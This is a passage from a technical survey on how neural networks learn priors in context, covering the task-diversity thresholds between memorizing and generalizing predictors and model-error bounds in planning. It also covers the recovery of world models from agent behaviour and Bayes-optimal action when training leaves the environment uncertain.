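Suppose a forecaster that follows the same rule was trained on sequences of four coin tosses and now sees 300 heads in 400 tosses. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would forecast heads with probability 301/402, or about 0.749. The fractional posterior counts the evidence as only three heads and one tail, so the forecast is 4/6, or about 0.667. Tosses beyond the fourth make the observed proportion of heads more accurate, but they don't make the forecaster more confident in it.

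For the accident problem, Cannella and colleagues prove a bound on regret that levels off at about 1/n, where n is the training length, instead of falling further as the input gets longer. Consistent with this bound, transformers in their experiments trained on 512 observations beat a strong classical estimator at that length and kept improving on longer inputs, but the improvement could flatten out. They also report that the outputs on longer inputs were close to those of the predicted fractional posterior. The theory doesn't explain the drift of the wind-tunnel transformers, because they use learned position information, which its assumptions don't cover.

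## Which prior a network learns from a limited set of tasks

The log-loss derivation implies that a network's prior will be the distribution of tasks in its training data. But a designer who wants a network to handle every task of some kind can usually train it only on a finite list. One possible prior gives equal weight to each task on the list and none to any other. Another is the wider distribution that the designer drew the list from. A Bayesian could reasonably start from either, and the two can lead to very different predictions on a new task.

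### Two predictors

Linear regression makes the difference easy to calculate. A task is a hidden weight vector w. Each example consists of an input x and a target y = wᵀx plus noise of variance σ², and the network must predict the target for a new input from the examples so far. Suppose the designer draws M weight vectors from a standard normal distribution and trains only on those. A Bayesian whose prior is the list estimates the weights as

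$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w_i, \qquad p_i \propto e^{-E_i/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where E_i is the sum of squared errors that the seen weight vector w_i makes on the examples so far, and the p_i add up to one. The estimate is thus an average of the seen weight vectors, each weighted by how well it fits the examples. A Bayesian whose prior is the normal distribution uses ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks its estimate towards zero:

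$$\hat{w}_{\text{gen}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

Here the rows of X are the inputs seen so far and y lists their targets. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these two the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible squared error on tasks from the list. The generalizing predictor has the lowest possible average error on fresh tasks from the normal distribution and doesn't need to store any training tasks.

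In a one-dimensional example, two training tasks have weights 0 and 1, the noise variance is 0.25, every input is 1, and the noise happens to be zero. If the true weight is 1, the memorizing predictor estimates 0.88 after one example and the generalizing predictor estimates 0.80. If the task is new and its weight is 0.4, the memorizing predictor estimates 0.17 after four examples and the generalizing predictor estimates 0.38. After sixteen examples, the generalizing predictor estimates 0.39, but the memorizing predictor estimates 0.002 because it assigns almost all its probability to 0, the training weight closer to 0.4.

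More evidence makes the memorizing predictor worse here because its prior gives the true task zero probability. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that, under some technical conditions, the posterior concentrates around the true task as examples accumulate if the training distribution gives that task positive weight.

### The task-diversity threshold

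In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured which of the two predictors a trained transformer resembles. They used eight-dimensional regression with up to 16 examples per sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. They varied the number of distinct weight vectors used to generate those sequences and tested the network on both training tasks and new ones, always with fresh inputs and noise.

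With up to about 64 (2⁶) training tasks, the network's error closely tracked the memorizing predictor's. The network was near-optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, and it needed far fewer tasks to get there than the memorizing predictor did.

Raventós and colleagues locate the threshold by testing how further training changes the network. Below the threshold, doubling the number of training sequences without adding tasks eventually makes the network more like the memorizing predictor, while above it the same change makes the network more like ridge regression. The switch came between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), whether they enlarged the training batches or trained for more steps. At the threshold, the memorizing predictor is still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the network's success cannot come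 from memorizing training tasks that happen to cover the space of possible tasks.

They also checked two simpler explanations. One is that the network memorizes the list imprecisely, which would blur its prior. To test this, they replaced each point in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks, but the network still did better. The other is that the network needed more training, but quadrupling the training time of a smaller network did not change the threshold.

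The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the dimension of the problem, to about 2¹⁵ tasks in 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ in 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Larger networks generally needed more tasks before they stopped memorizing. The smaller network, with four layers of half the width, had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹², about an eighth of the main network's. It also has about an eighth as many weights in its layers, which suggests that memory capacity matters. But the threshold can't simply be proportional to the number of weights, since widening the main network didn't raise it.

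### Better on new tasks because training falls short

The memorizing predictor minimises the training loss by definition, so a network that matches ridge regression has a training loss above the minimum. If training had reached that minimum, the network would have been worse at new tasks.

This is compatible with the derivation, which assumed enough capacity and a training process that reaches the minimum. But the derivation can't explain why the network ends up close to ridge regression rather than one of the many other solutions that miss the minimum. Ridge regression isn't simply a transformer's default either. When Raventós and colleagues drew the weights from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, networks above the threshold learned the optimal estimator for that distribution. The researchers suggest that some implicit regularization in training favours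 such solutions, but they don't identify it.

Other models show a similar dependence on diversity. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss falls steadily at every level of diversity, while test loss rises during training with 10 tasks and falls with 100. The effect on training accuracy varies more between models. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares a kernel learner, which works with fixed features, and a feature learner, which adapts its features to the data. More diverse tasks made the kernel learner better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, while they mainly improved the feature learner's generalization. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy rather than by the number of tasks, and shows that enough diversity allows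 generalization to regions where the training distribution has zero density.

### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues try to explain why training would favour either predictor. They treat the network as a weighted average of the two,

$$q = s(\eta)\,p_{\text{mem}} + (1 - s(\eta))\,p_{\text{gen}}$$

where s is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability. The log odds in favour of memorizing after N training steps are

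$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}}) - \ln 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)$$

L is a predictor's average loss on the training tasks. K is its complexity, ideally the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute that length in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compress the code and data for each predictor and use the size of the smallest resulting file. The memorizing predictor's file grows with the number of tasks because it has to include them all. The other three quantities are estimated by fitting the formula to the network's outputs. Of these, α sets how quickly the returns to further training diminish, β sets how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall scale.

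Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The memorizing predictor's lower loss counts for more as training continues, and eventually it can outweigh the complexity term. The network then loses an ability it had, which researchers call transient generalization. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta})}{\gamma\,(L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{mem}})}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

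A longer list delays the switch because it raises the complexity of memorizing and shrinks the advantage in loss. If α were one half, doubling the numerator would make the switch come four times later, and halving the loss advantage as well would make it sixteen times later. The account therefore predicts that the time to memorization grows faster than the number of tasks. It also predicts that behaviour changes rapidly near the crossover.

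Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task and on predicting draws from an urn with unknown proportions of balls. They made 72 maps of behaviour across training times and numbers of tasks, each from 11 training runs. The formula's predictions matched the transformer's outputs with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, an agreement of 0.92 for classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. The predicted weight on memorizing correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the network's measured position between the two predictors. This correlation is more informative than the match with the outputs, because the two predictors make similar forecasts when the list of tasks is long, and almost any average of them would then fit the outputs well.

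The urn experiments also confirmed that time to memorization grows faster than proportionally, though the last two switches came later than predicted. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway to the memorizing predictor, which the formula doesn't allow. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes fixed this, but small changes in the setup could undo the improvement. In three classification conditions, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the generalizing predictor's file size by five to get a good fit. Compressed file size is evidently an imperfect measure of complexity for a transformer. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) explains the same shift from ridge regression to memorizing by a similar trade-off, but measures complexity in the trained networks themselves. It predicts the trade-off only qualitatively.

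The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found that further training brings the network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues call this claim refuted, because in their runs with 256 and 512 tasks the network approached both predictors, but approached the memorizing one faster. They think it would eventually memorize at every level of diversity they examined. The two observations are compatible, since a network can move closer to ridge regression while approaching the memorizing predictor even faster. The experiments also aren't directly comparable, because the newer ones used a noise variance of only about 0.03, which makes it easier to recognise a task from the list. For linear regression, it remains open whether networks above the threshold never memorize or do so only after very long training.

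### Four predictors and two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both a delay and a boundary. Their tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states, and a two-layer transformer trains on sequences from a fixed list of chains. They compared the network with four reference predictors:

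| Prior | Uses how often each state occurs | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| The list of training chains | 1-Mem | 2-Mem |
| The wider distribution of chains | 1-Gen | 2-Gen |

2-Mem is optimal for chains on the list, and 2-Gen is optimal for new chains. Networks began near 1-Gen regardless of the list's length. With fewer than about 94 chains, they moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more, they switched abruptly to 2-Gen, but eventually drifted to 2-Mem if the list had fewer than an estimated 7,000 chains. Gibson and colleagues expect networks trained on longer lists to stay at 2-Gen indefinitely.

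The lower threshold appears to depend on which solution forms first. Slowing the learning of the generalizing circuit alone roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the true identity of the chain raised it tenfold. Among 64 networks trained with different random seeds on 94 chains, some soon began to generalize, while others never did within 50,000 iterations. So the prior a network learns can depend on chance as well as on the training data.

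The upper threshold appears to come from limited capacity, mainly in the part of the network that turns a chain's identity into forecasts. The figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from how steeply the time to memorization rises as the list gets longer. A second method, based on the share of chains memorized, gives about 5,000. Training loss was still falling slowly in the largest cases, so nobody has seen a network settle permanently into generalizing.

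The two priors also correspond to different circuits. The 2-Gen circuit looks up earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. The 2-Mem circuit condenses the sequence into a single vector, which later layers use to retrieve the right transition probabilities. Linear readouts suggest that this vector encodes the posterior over the listed chains. Decoding alone would be weak evidence that the network uses this information, as the untrained LSTMs showed. But when Gibson and colleagues moved the vector from one sequence into another, the network made forecasts for the first sequence's chain, so it does use the information. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025) also reports separate mechanisms within one network, and describes only one of them as "Bayesian-style".

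### Are these networks Bayesian?

Raventós and colleagues' evidence supports their claim that networks above the threshold are non-Bayesian *with respect to the training tasks*. This claim is narrower than their title, which simply says "non-Bayesian." Ridge regression is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes for a normal prior, so the networks match that prior rather than the one given by the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues say the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning (adapting to a task from examples in the input, with no change to the network's weights) is Bayesian. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) defends the Bayesian label without qualification and reports that a transformer's gap from the Bayes predictor generally shrinks with more training sequences and longer contexts.

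In the main experiment, each of the 32,768 weight vectors recurred about 3,900 times. Draws from a continuous distribution would not repeat like this, so the repetition is overwhelming evidence that the tasks come from a finite list. There are enough vectors to recognise a normal distribution, but a Bayesian who was unsure about the distribution of tasks would prefer ridge regression only if they had a strong prior against long lists or discounted the evidence.

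Wurgaft and colleagues assume both a simplicity bias and a factor N^(1−α). The simplicity bias is a prior over predictors, and a Bayesian may hold any prior. The factor is harder to call Bayesian because it makes later training data count for less than Bayes' rule requires. They cautiously conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian given these constraints, which is a weaker claim than Bayes-optimality for a stated prior.

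Almost any system counts as Bayesian if the prior may be chosen after seeing its predictions. A system that gives probabilities for the next symbol also defines a probability for every whole sequence. If we assign a prior of one to the hypothesis that sequences occur with those probabilities, the system is exactly Bayes-optimal, however inaccurate its forecasts. Even a network stuck at 1-Gen would be Bayes-optimal under a suitable prior in which each state is independent of the one before.

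The claim that a network is Bayesian becomes testable when someone fixes the hypotheses first. In linear regression, every prior over weight vectors implies that shuffling the earlier examples leaves the prediction unchanged and that doubling the new input doubles it. A network that fails either check isn't Bayesian for any such prior. Researchers apply related coherence tests to language models. Fixing the prior as well makes the test stricter. The comparison with ridge regression does this, because the process that generated the tasks determines the whole formula, including the amount of shrinkage. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three parameters and then predicted conditions they had left out of the fit, which also tests the claim. Their fivefold correction for classification is closer to choosing a prior afterwards.

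The designer has little direct control over which prior a network learns. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary Bayesian modelling lets the user choose the prior and the likelihood, but with in-context learning, training sets the balance between them and the user has no way to adjust it.

Networks partway between the two predictors allow a sharper test. Suppose a Bayesian in the one-dimensional example starts with even odds that the task is on the list or new. After sixteen examples from the task with weight 0.4, it should give the list a probability of about 2.5% and estimate about 0.38. An average that always weights both predictors at one half would estimate 0.20. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues describes this kind of fixed average, because its weights are set in training and don't change with the examples in the input. But they fitted it only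 to sequences from the training tasks, and haven't yet tested whether a network relies less on the list when the task is new.

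## How model accuracy and decision quality constrain each other

A network can turn its forecasts into choices by planning with a world model, which is whatever inside a system lets it predict the results of its actions. The agent finds the policy that would earn the most reward if the model were true, then follows that policy in the real environment. An accurate model guarantees good decisions, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the agent plans further ahead. Conversely, if an agent makes good enough decisions over a wide enough range of tasks, an observer can recover an accurate model from its behaviour.

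### What a small model error can cost

Suppose the agent knows the rewards, each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gᵗ, where g is the discount factor. The total discounted reward then can't exceed 1/(1 − g). Suppose also that, for every state and action, the model's next-state probabilities P̂ are within e of the true probabilities P in total variation.

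Fix a policy and let V(s) be its true value from state s and V̂(s) its value in the model. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the values differ only in what follows:

$$\hat V(s)-V(s)=g\sum_{s'}\left[\hat P(s')-P(s')\right]\hat V(s')+g\sum_{s'}P(s')\left[\hat V(s')-V(s')\right]$$

The first sum is the difference between two averages of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1/(1 − g), so it is at most e/(1 − g). The second is at most D, the largest error in value at any state. So D ≤ ge/(1 − g) + gD, which gives D ≤ ge/(1 − g)².

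The model may underrate the best policy by up to D and overrate the agent's chosen policy by up to D. Since the chosen policy looks at least as good in the model, the real loss is at most 2D:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2ge}{(1-g)^2}$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the simulation lemma. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 1.8, and the maximum possible reward is 10. With g = 0.99, the bound is 198, which guarantees nothing because the maximum possible reward is only 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the possible reward at g = 0.99, e would have to be about 0.00005.

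The bound is pessimistic, but small model errors can cause large losses. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 1 at every step and has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. A model that leaves out breakdowns has e = 0.01. At g = 0.99, the machine is worth 100 in the model but only about 50 in reality. If another machine reliably yields 0.99 per step, the planner will choose the fragile one and lose almost half of the available reward. At g = 0.9, the same mistake loses about 7%.

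In one-off decisions, errors can't compound over successive steps. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that when an agent plans with a slightly wrong causal model, its regret grows only in proportion to the model's error.

As in the two-pull problem, misjudging the odds does not reduce the expected reward when the choice stays the same. With the two machines, the choice would stay the same if the reliable one paid only 0.4 per step.

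### The optimizer's curse

An action can look best either because it is good or because the model overrates it, so an agent that picks the best-looking action tends to overestimate its value, even if the model's errors are too low as often as too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten actions are equally good and the agent's estimate of each has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.54 too high on average, and with a hundred actions it will be about 2.51 too high.

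A correct prior removes the bias. Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an estimate x has error variance σ². The posterior mean is then

$$m = \frac{x}{1+\sigma^2}$$

With ten actions and σ² = 1, the highest estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that action averages only 1.09. The highest posterior mean also averages 1.09. The posterior mean is the average true value over all cases with the same data. The agent's choice depends only on the data, so choosing doesn't change that average.

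This works only if the prior is right. In the first example the ten actions were equally good, so the correct prior has zero variance and the agent should ignore the differences between its estimates. An agent that assumed a variance of 1 would still overrate its choice by 0.77.

Shrinking the estimates can also change which action the agent should choose when some estimates are noisier than others. An estimate of 2 with error variance 3 shrinks to 0.5, while an estimate of 1.2 with error variance 0.2 shrinks to 1.0. The second action is then better, ignoring what the agent would learn from either one.

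A Bayesian planner applies the same correction to whole models by averaging over them instead of relying on the one that fits best. Suppose the agent has watched the fragile machine for 50 steps without a breakdown, a result that occurs 61% of the time. Under the best-fitting model, which has no breakdowns, the machine is worth 100. An agent with a uniform prior over the breakdown rate would value it at about 47 and choose the reliable machine.

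### Recovering a model from responses to change

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that it establishes only that some optimal controller of a system is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. This is weaker than the common summary of the theorem, that every good controller of a system must contain a model of it. Richens and Everitt's own theorem requires much more of the agent and yields a much stronger conclusion.

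The agent in their theorem makes a single decision. The variables that affect its reward form a causal Bayesian network, a graph showing which variables directly influence others, along with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The decision doesn't influence these variables. For example, a classifier's label doesn't change the image. An experimenter changes the environment, and the agent learns what the change is. The experimenter may fix a variable, transform its value, or randomise between such changes with known probabilities.

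Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ after every such change, and no single policy is best in every environment. Then for almost all tasks of this kind, an observer who knows the reward function can recover the network for all the variables that influence the reward. The recovered probabilities are exact for an optimal agent, and their error grows linearly in δ when δ is small, though the observer may miss weak causal links. The result doesn't cover all tasks because in special cases the agent has no reason to track a variable that influences the reward, such as one that changes only the spread of the reward and not its average.

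The recovery works by finding the point where the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a plant will flower, and fertilised plants flower 80% of the time. An experimenter fertilises the plant but also removes its buds with probability 1 − q, so it flowers with probability 0.8q. An optimal agent switches its prediction when this probability reaches one half, at q = 0.625. An experimenter who sees the switch there can infer that the flowering rate is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating the procedure without fertiliser shows whether fertiliser makes a difference. If the agent's regret may be as high as 0.08, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.575 and q = 0.675, and the experimenter could only narrow the rate to between 0.74 and 0.87.

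Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a binary decision and two hidden binary variables, and recovered approximate causal models from the agents' decisions.

### Recovering a model from success at many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead of the environment and let the agent's actions affect what happens next. The environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state, and the transition probabilities never change. Every state must be reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The theorem then says that the agent's policy determines every transition probability P to within

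$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability one half and n = 101, the model's error is at most 0.07 if the agent is optimal and at most 0.10 if it succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent. If the goals are long enough, the model can be arbitrarily accurate at any failure rate below 100%.

In the extraction procedure, the observer again looks for a switch in the agent's choice. To learn how often action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, the observer offers the agent two goals. Both require the agent to return to *s* and take action *a* a fixed number of times. The first is met if *s′* follows at most *k* times, and the second if it follows more than *k* times. The two goals begin with different actions, so the agent's first move reveals its choice.

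Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and there are 20 attempts. The chance of at most five occurrences is 42%, and the chance of at most six is 61%, so an optimal agent switches at k = 6 and the procedure estimates the probability as (6 − ½)/20 = 0.275. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come at 5, 6 or 7, which keeps the estimate between 0.225 and 0.325. Even a mediocre agent's choices give an estimate this close because the theorem assumes that the agent does passably on *every* goal, and an agent that chose the much less likely side of a bet would violate that assumption.

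Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most 5 possible outcomes. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The table shows the average error in the recovered transition probabilities.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
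| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Longer goals reduce the error only up to a point, probably because the procedure recovers what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. With 10,000 steps, the agent has about 100 observations of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations produces an average error of about 0.03.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovery procedure still worked when average regret was low. However, these agents planned with an explicit model that the researchers had built in, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can extract a model from behaviour, not whether an agent trained without a built-in model learns one.

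### Bets, averages and hidden states

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement on every goal with a bound on average regret. He also allows agents that act at random some of the time. His proof starts from a bet between an event with probability p and its complement. Let m be the distance of p from one half, and w the probability that the agent bets on the less likely side. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is

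$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

If p = 0.8 and the agent bets wrongly 10% of the time, its success rate is 0.74 instead of 0.80, and its regret is 7.5%. If p = 0.51, the same error rate produces a regret of only 0.4%. Low average regret therefore means the agent rarely makes the wrong bet when the odds are lopsided, but it is weak evidence about bets that are close to even.

Applying this to the goals of Richens and colleagues gives a bound on the average error of the recovered model. One part of the bound falls as the number of attempts grows, but another is proportional to average regret and remains however long the goals are. The second part remains because an agent can have an average regret of 2% by failing completely on 2% of the goals, and longer versions of the other goals won't reveal what it doesn't know about the ones it fails.

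The problem is harder when the agent sees only part of its environment. Here Nayebi asks how likely a sequence of observations is, given the agent's history and a planned series of actions. Bets at even odds are no longer enough to recover this probability, because an agent will bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bets are always the same.

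The solution is to have the agent choose between betting on the event and taking a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to vary that chance. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal agent facing an event of probability 0.72 will prefer the event to the first seven of the ten, so the estimated probability is 0.7. With K lotteries, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²).

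If the hidden state includes which task the agent faces, the probability of future observations given its history is the Bayesian posterior predictive. Nayebi's "regret" in this setting is an optimality gap, because he compares the agent with the best bettor who has the same history. If an agent has a small gap on enough of these bets, its behavior must therefore reveal approximately correct posterior predictive probabilities.

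Such an agent also needs memory. Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way, and its average regret over the two will be 37.5% whichever way it bets. It can achieve lower regret on such pairs only if its memory distinguishes the two histories.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to agents that must work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and every good policy passes through that state, an agent that does well in both must have different memories there. For example, if the wrong action lowers expected discounted reward by 0.5 and the agent is within 0.05 of the optimum in both environments, its two distributions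 of memory states must differ by at least 0.8 in total variation.

An agent can distinguish two environments without knowing how either works, so the paper adds a second theorem. If the agent's memory is sufficient to predict the value of every action for a rich set of one-step goals, a decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from it. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, because such a memory already contains the transition probabilities in another form. Yamin and colleagues also assume without proof that small errors in the decoded model cause only small planning errors. This follows from the simulation lemma when the errors are small in total variation.

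The experiments used a corridor that ends in a fork. In half of the episodes, the "up" and "down" actions were secretly swapped. An agent without memory reached the right end 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it would have achieved by picking a branch at random and sticking to it. An agent that saw its last three steps succeeded 88% of the time. Recurrent networks succeeded 75% to 78% of the time. A recurrent network that was told whether the actions were swapped scored in the same range, so the remaining failures probably reflect training difficulties.

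On the first visit to the fork, a simple classifier could not detect from any agent's memory whether the actions were swapped. On later visits, it was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without memory. A decoder trained on one recurrent network's memory cut the error in predicting the next state from 46% to 17%.

These results illustrate the need for memory, but they don't quite test the first theorem. Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with one that knows which environment it is in. No agent can know this on its first visit to the fork, so none can meet the theorem's condition there. An agent that knew the environment would have no reason to return to the fork, so the theorem doesn't cover later visits either.

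### Does acting well imply an accurate model?

Whether acting well implies having an accurate model depends first on what "well" means. Apart from Nayebi's results on hidden states, these theorems assume low regret relative to the best policy for the true environment. A Bayes-optimal agent that has just entered an unfamiliar environment can have high regret, so the theorems don't imply that its model is accurate. It may have only well-calibrated beliefs about several very different possibilities.

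The range of goals matters as much. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, recovering every transition with 50 attempts each requires about 100,000 goals. Most of these are odd, such as making a particular transition happen at most 17 times out of 50. An agent that reliably reaches useful places may never face such goals. Nayebi writes that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish states "that are never tested by the goals".

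Rare events are especially easy to miss. If the fragile machine can be repaired and has a 1% chance of breaking down at each use, an optimal agent asked to bet on whether it will break down within 50 uses bets that it won't, just as it would if breakdowns were impossible. A breakdown becomes the better bet only at 69 uses or more. The theorem doesn't cover a breakdown that nobody can repair, because the agent could never return to the earlier states, but an error about this kind of breakdown reduced the planner's reward by almost half.

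Optimal behavior on one-step goals determines even less about transition probabilities. If one action reaches a target with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the best choice is the same as if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for all one-step goals puts no bounds on any individual transition probability. The policy can still show which action is more likely to reach the target. Such an agent may therefore know a good deal about its environment without having a model that could simulate it.

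If two variables change together at every step, even a full transition model generally doesn't determine which one influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

Finally, an observer can sometimes recover a model from an agent's policy even though the agent doesn't use that model. For example, an observer could extract accurate transition probabilities from a lookup table of the best first action for each of the 100,000 goals, although using the table involves no prediction or planning. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. An agent may also have an accurate model but plan so badly that its behaviour doesn't reveal it.

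To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers have to intervene, as Gibson and colleagues did when they transferred a vector between sequences. Richens and Everitt cite another example, a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. When researchers altered its internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered position, even for positions outside its training distribution. Probes of beliefs in language models need the same kind of check.

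## Acting in an environment the training data did not pin down

A finite set of training examples usually fits several different environments, and an agent in a new situation doesn't know which of them it is in. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that a policy that is optimal in training can therefore do badly in new situations, even ones from the same distribution as the training situations.

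Their example is a robot that must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can follow a map that always marks the right enclosure. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows. The map shows the otters' location, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense, but the robot has epistemic uncertainty about how to read maps.

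### The epistemic POMDP

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and some fixed rule from states to actions is optimal. In a partially observable one (POMDP), part of the state is hidden. Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the posterior over the environments M that might have produced it. Ghosh and colleagues define an *epistemic POMDP* whose full state is the pair (M, s). Chance draws M from the posterior at the start of an episode, and M stays fixed until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary state s but never M. A policy π earns on average

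$$J(\pi) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid D)\,J_M(\pi)$$

where J_M is its expected reward in environment M. If the true environment came from the prior, this is also the policy's expected reward in the test, so the policy that maximises it is Bayes-optimal.

The construction is a special case of the Bayes-adaptive process from the first section. The posterior from training serves as the prior for the test, and the agent has only one episode to learn more.

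### Guessing a label

Suppose an agent must name the item in a picture and may keep guessing until it is right. The agent gives "shirt" a probability of 0.5, "coat" 0.3 and "dress" 0.2. Each candidate environment assigns the picture one label, and the optimal policy in that environment is to name that label every time.

The best policy across all three environments is to guess by elimination, trying "shirt", then "coat", then "dress". This takes 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 guesses on average. The agent has to remember its failed guesses, because they are evidence about which environment it is in and the picture doesn't change after a failure.

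An agent without memory must guess with the same probabilities every time. If it names label y with probability π(y) and y is correct, it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average. It should therefore minimise the sum of p(y)/π(y), where p(y) is its belief, subject to the π(y) adding up to one. The solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \sqrt{p(y)}, \qquad \text{expected guesses} = \Big(\sum_y \sqrt{p(y)}\Big)^2$$

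Here the best probabilities are about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the agent needs 2.9 guesses on average. Guessing uniformly takes 3, and so does guessing with probabilities equal to the beliefs. If the agent always says "shirt", it succeeds at once half the time and fails forever the other half. Guessing randomly is thus much better than repeating a mistake, though much worse than remembering which guesses have failed. With only one guess allowed, always naming the likeliest label is optimal, so the problem doesn't arise in ordinary image classification.

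Ghosh and colleagues ran this game on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures with ten labels. They trained DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 10,000 images. It lost one point for each wrong guess and had at most 20 guesses per episode. To rule out poor exploration, they gave the algorithm the result of every possible guess for every training image. On a new image, the trained policy either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess.

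Two simple variants did better on new images. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the labels in order of a classifier's confidence. All three performed equally well in training, so the training reward did not favor the better two. If the first guess is right for 90% of new images, repeating it loses an average of 2 points per image, because it loses 20 points on one image in ten. Guessing at random after a mistake loses about 0.9 points per image, and working through the labels in order loses only 0.1 if the second guess is always right.

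### Actions that no candidate environment recommends

A policy that is optimal in nearly all candidate environments can still be unsafe. Suppose there are two candidate environments, and an action earns 1 per step in the first, which has probability 99%, but loses 199 per step in the second. Always taking the action is optimal with probability 99%, but it loses 1 per step on average. Choosing at random between the action and doing nothing, which earns 0, loses only half as much.

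The best action under uncertainty can also be suboptimal in every candidate environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely. In the first, action A earns 1 and action B loses 2. In the second, these rewards are reversed. Doing nothing earns 0 in both. A and B each lose 0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should do nothing, although an agent that knew the environment never would. Mixing the optimal policies of the two environments cannot produce this behaviour, because one always chooses A and the other always chooses B.

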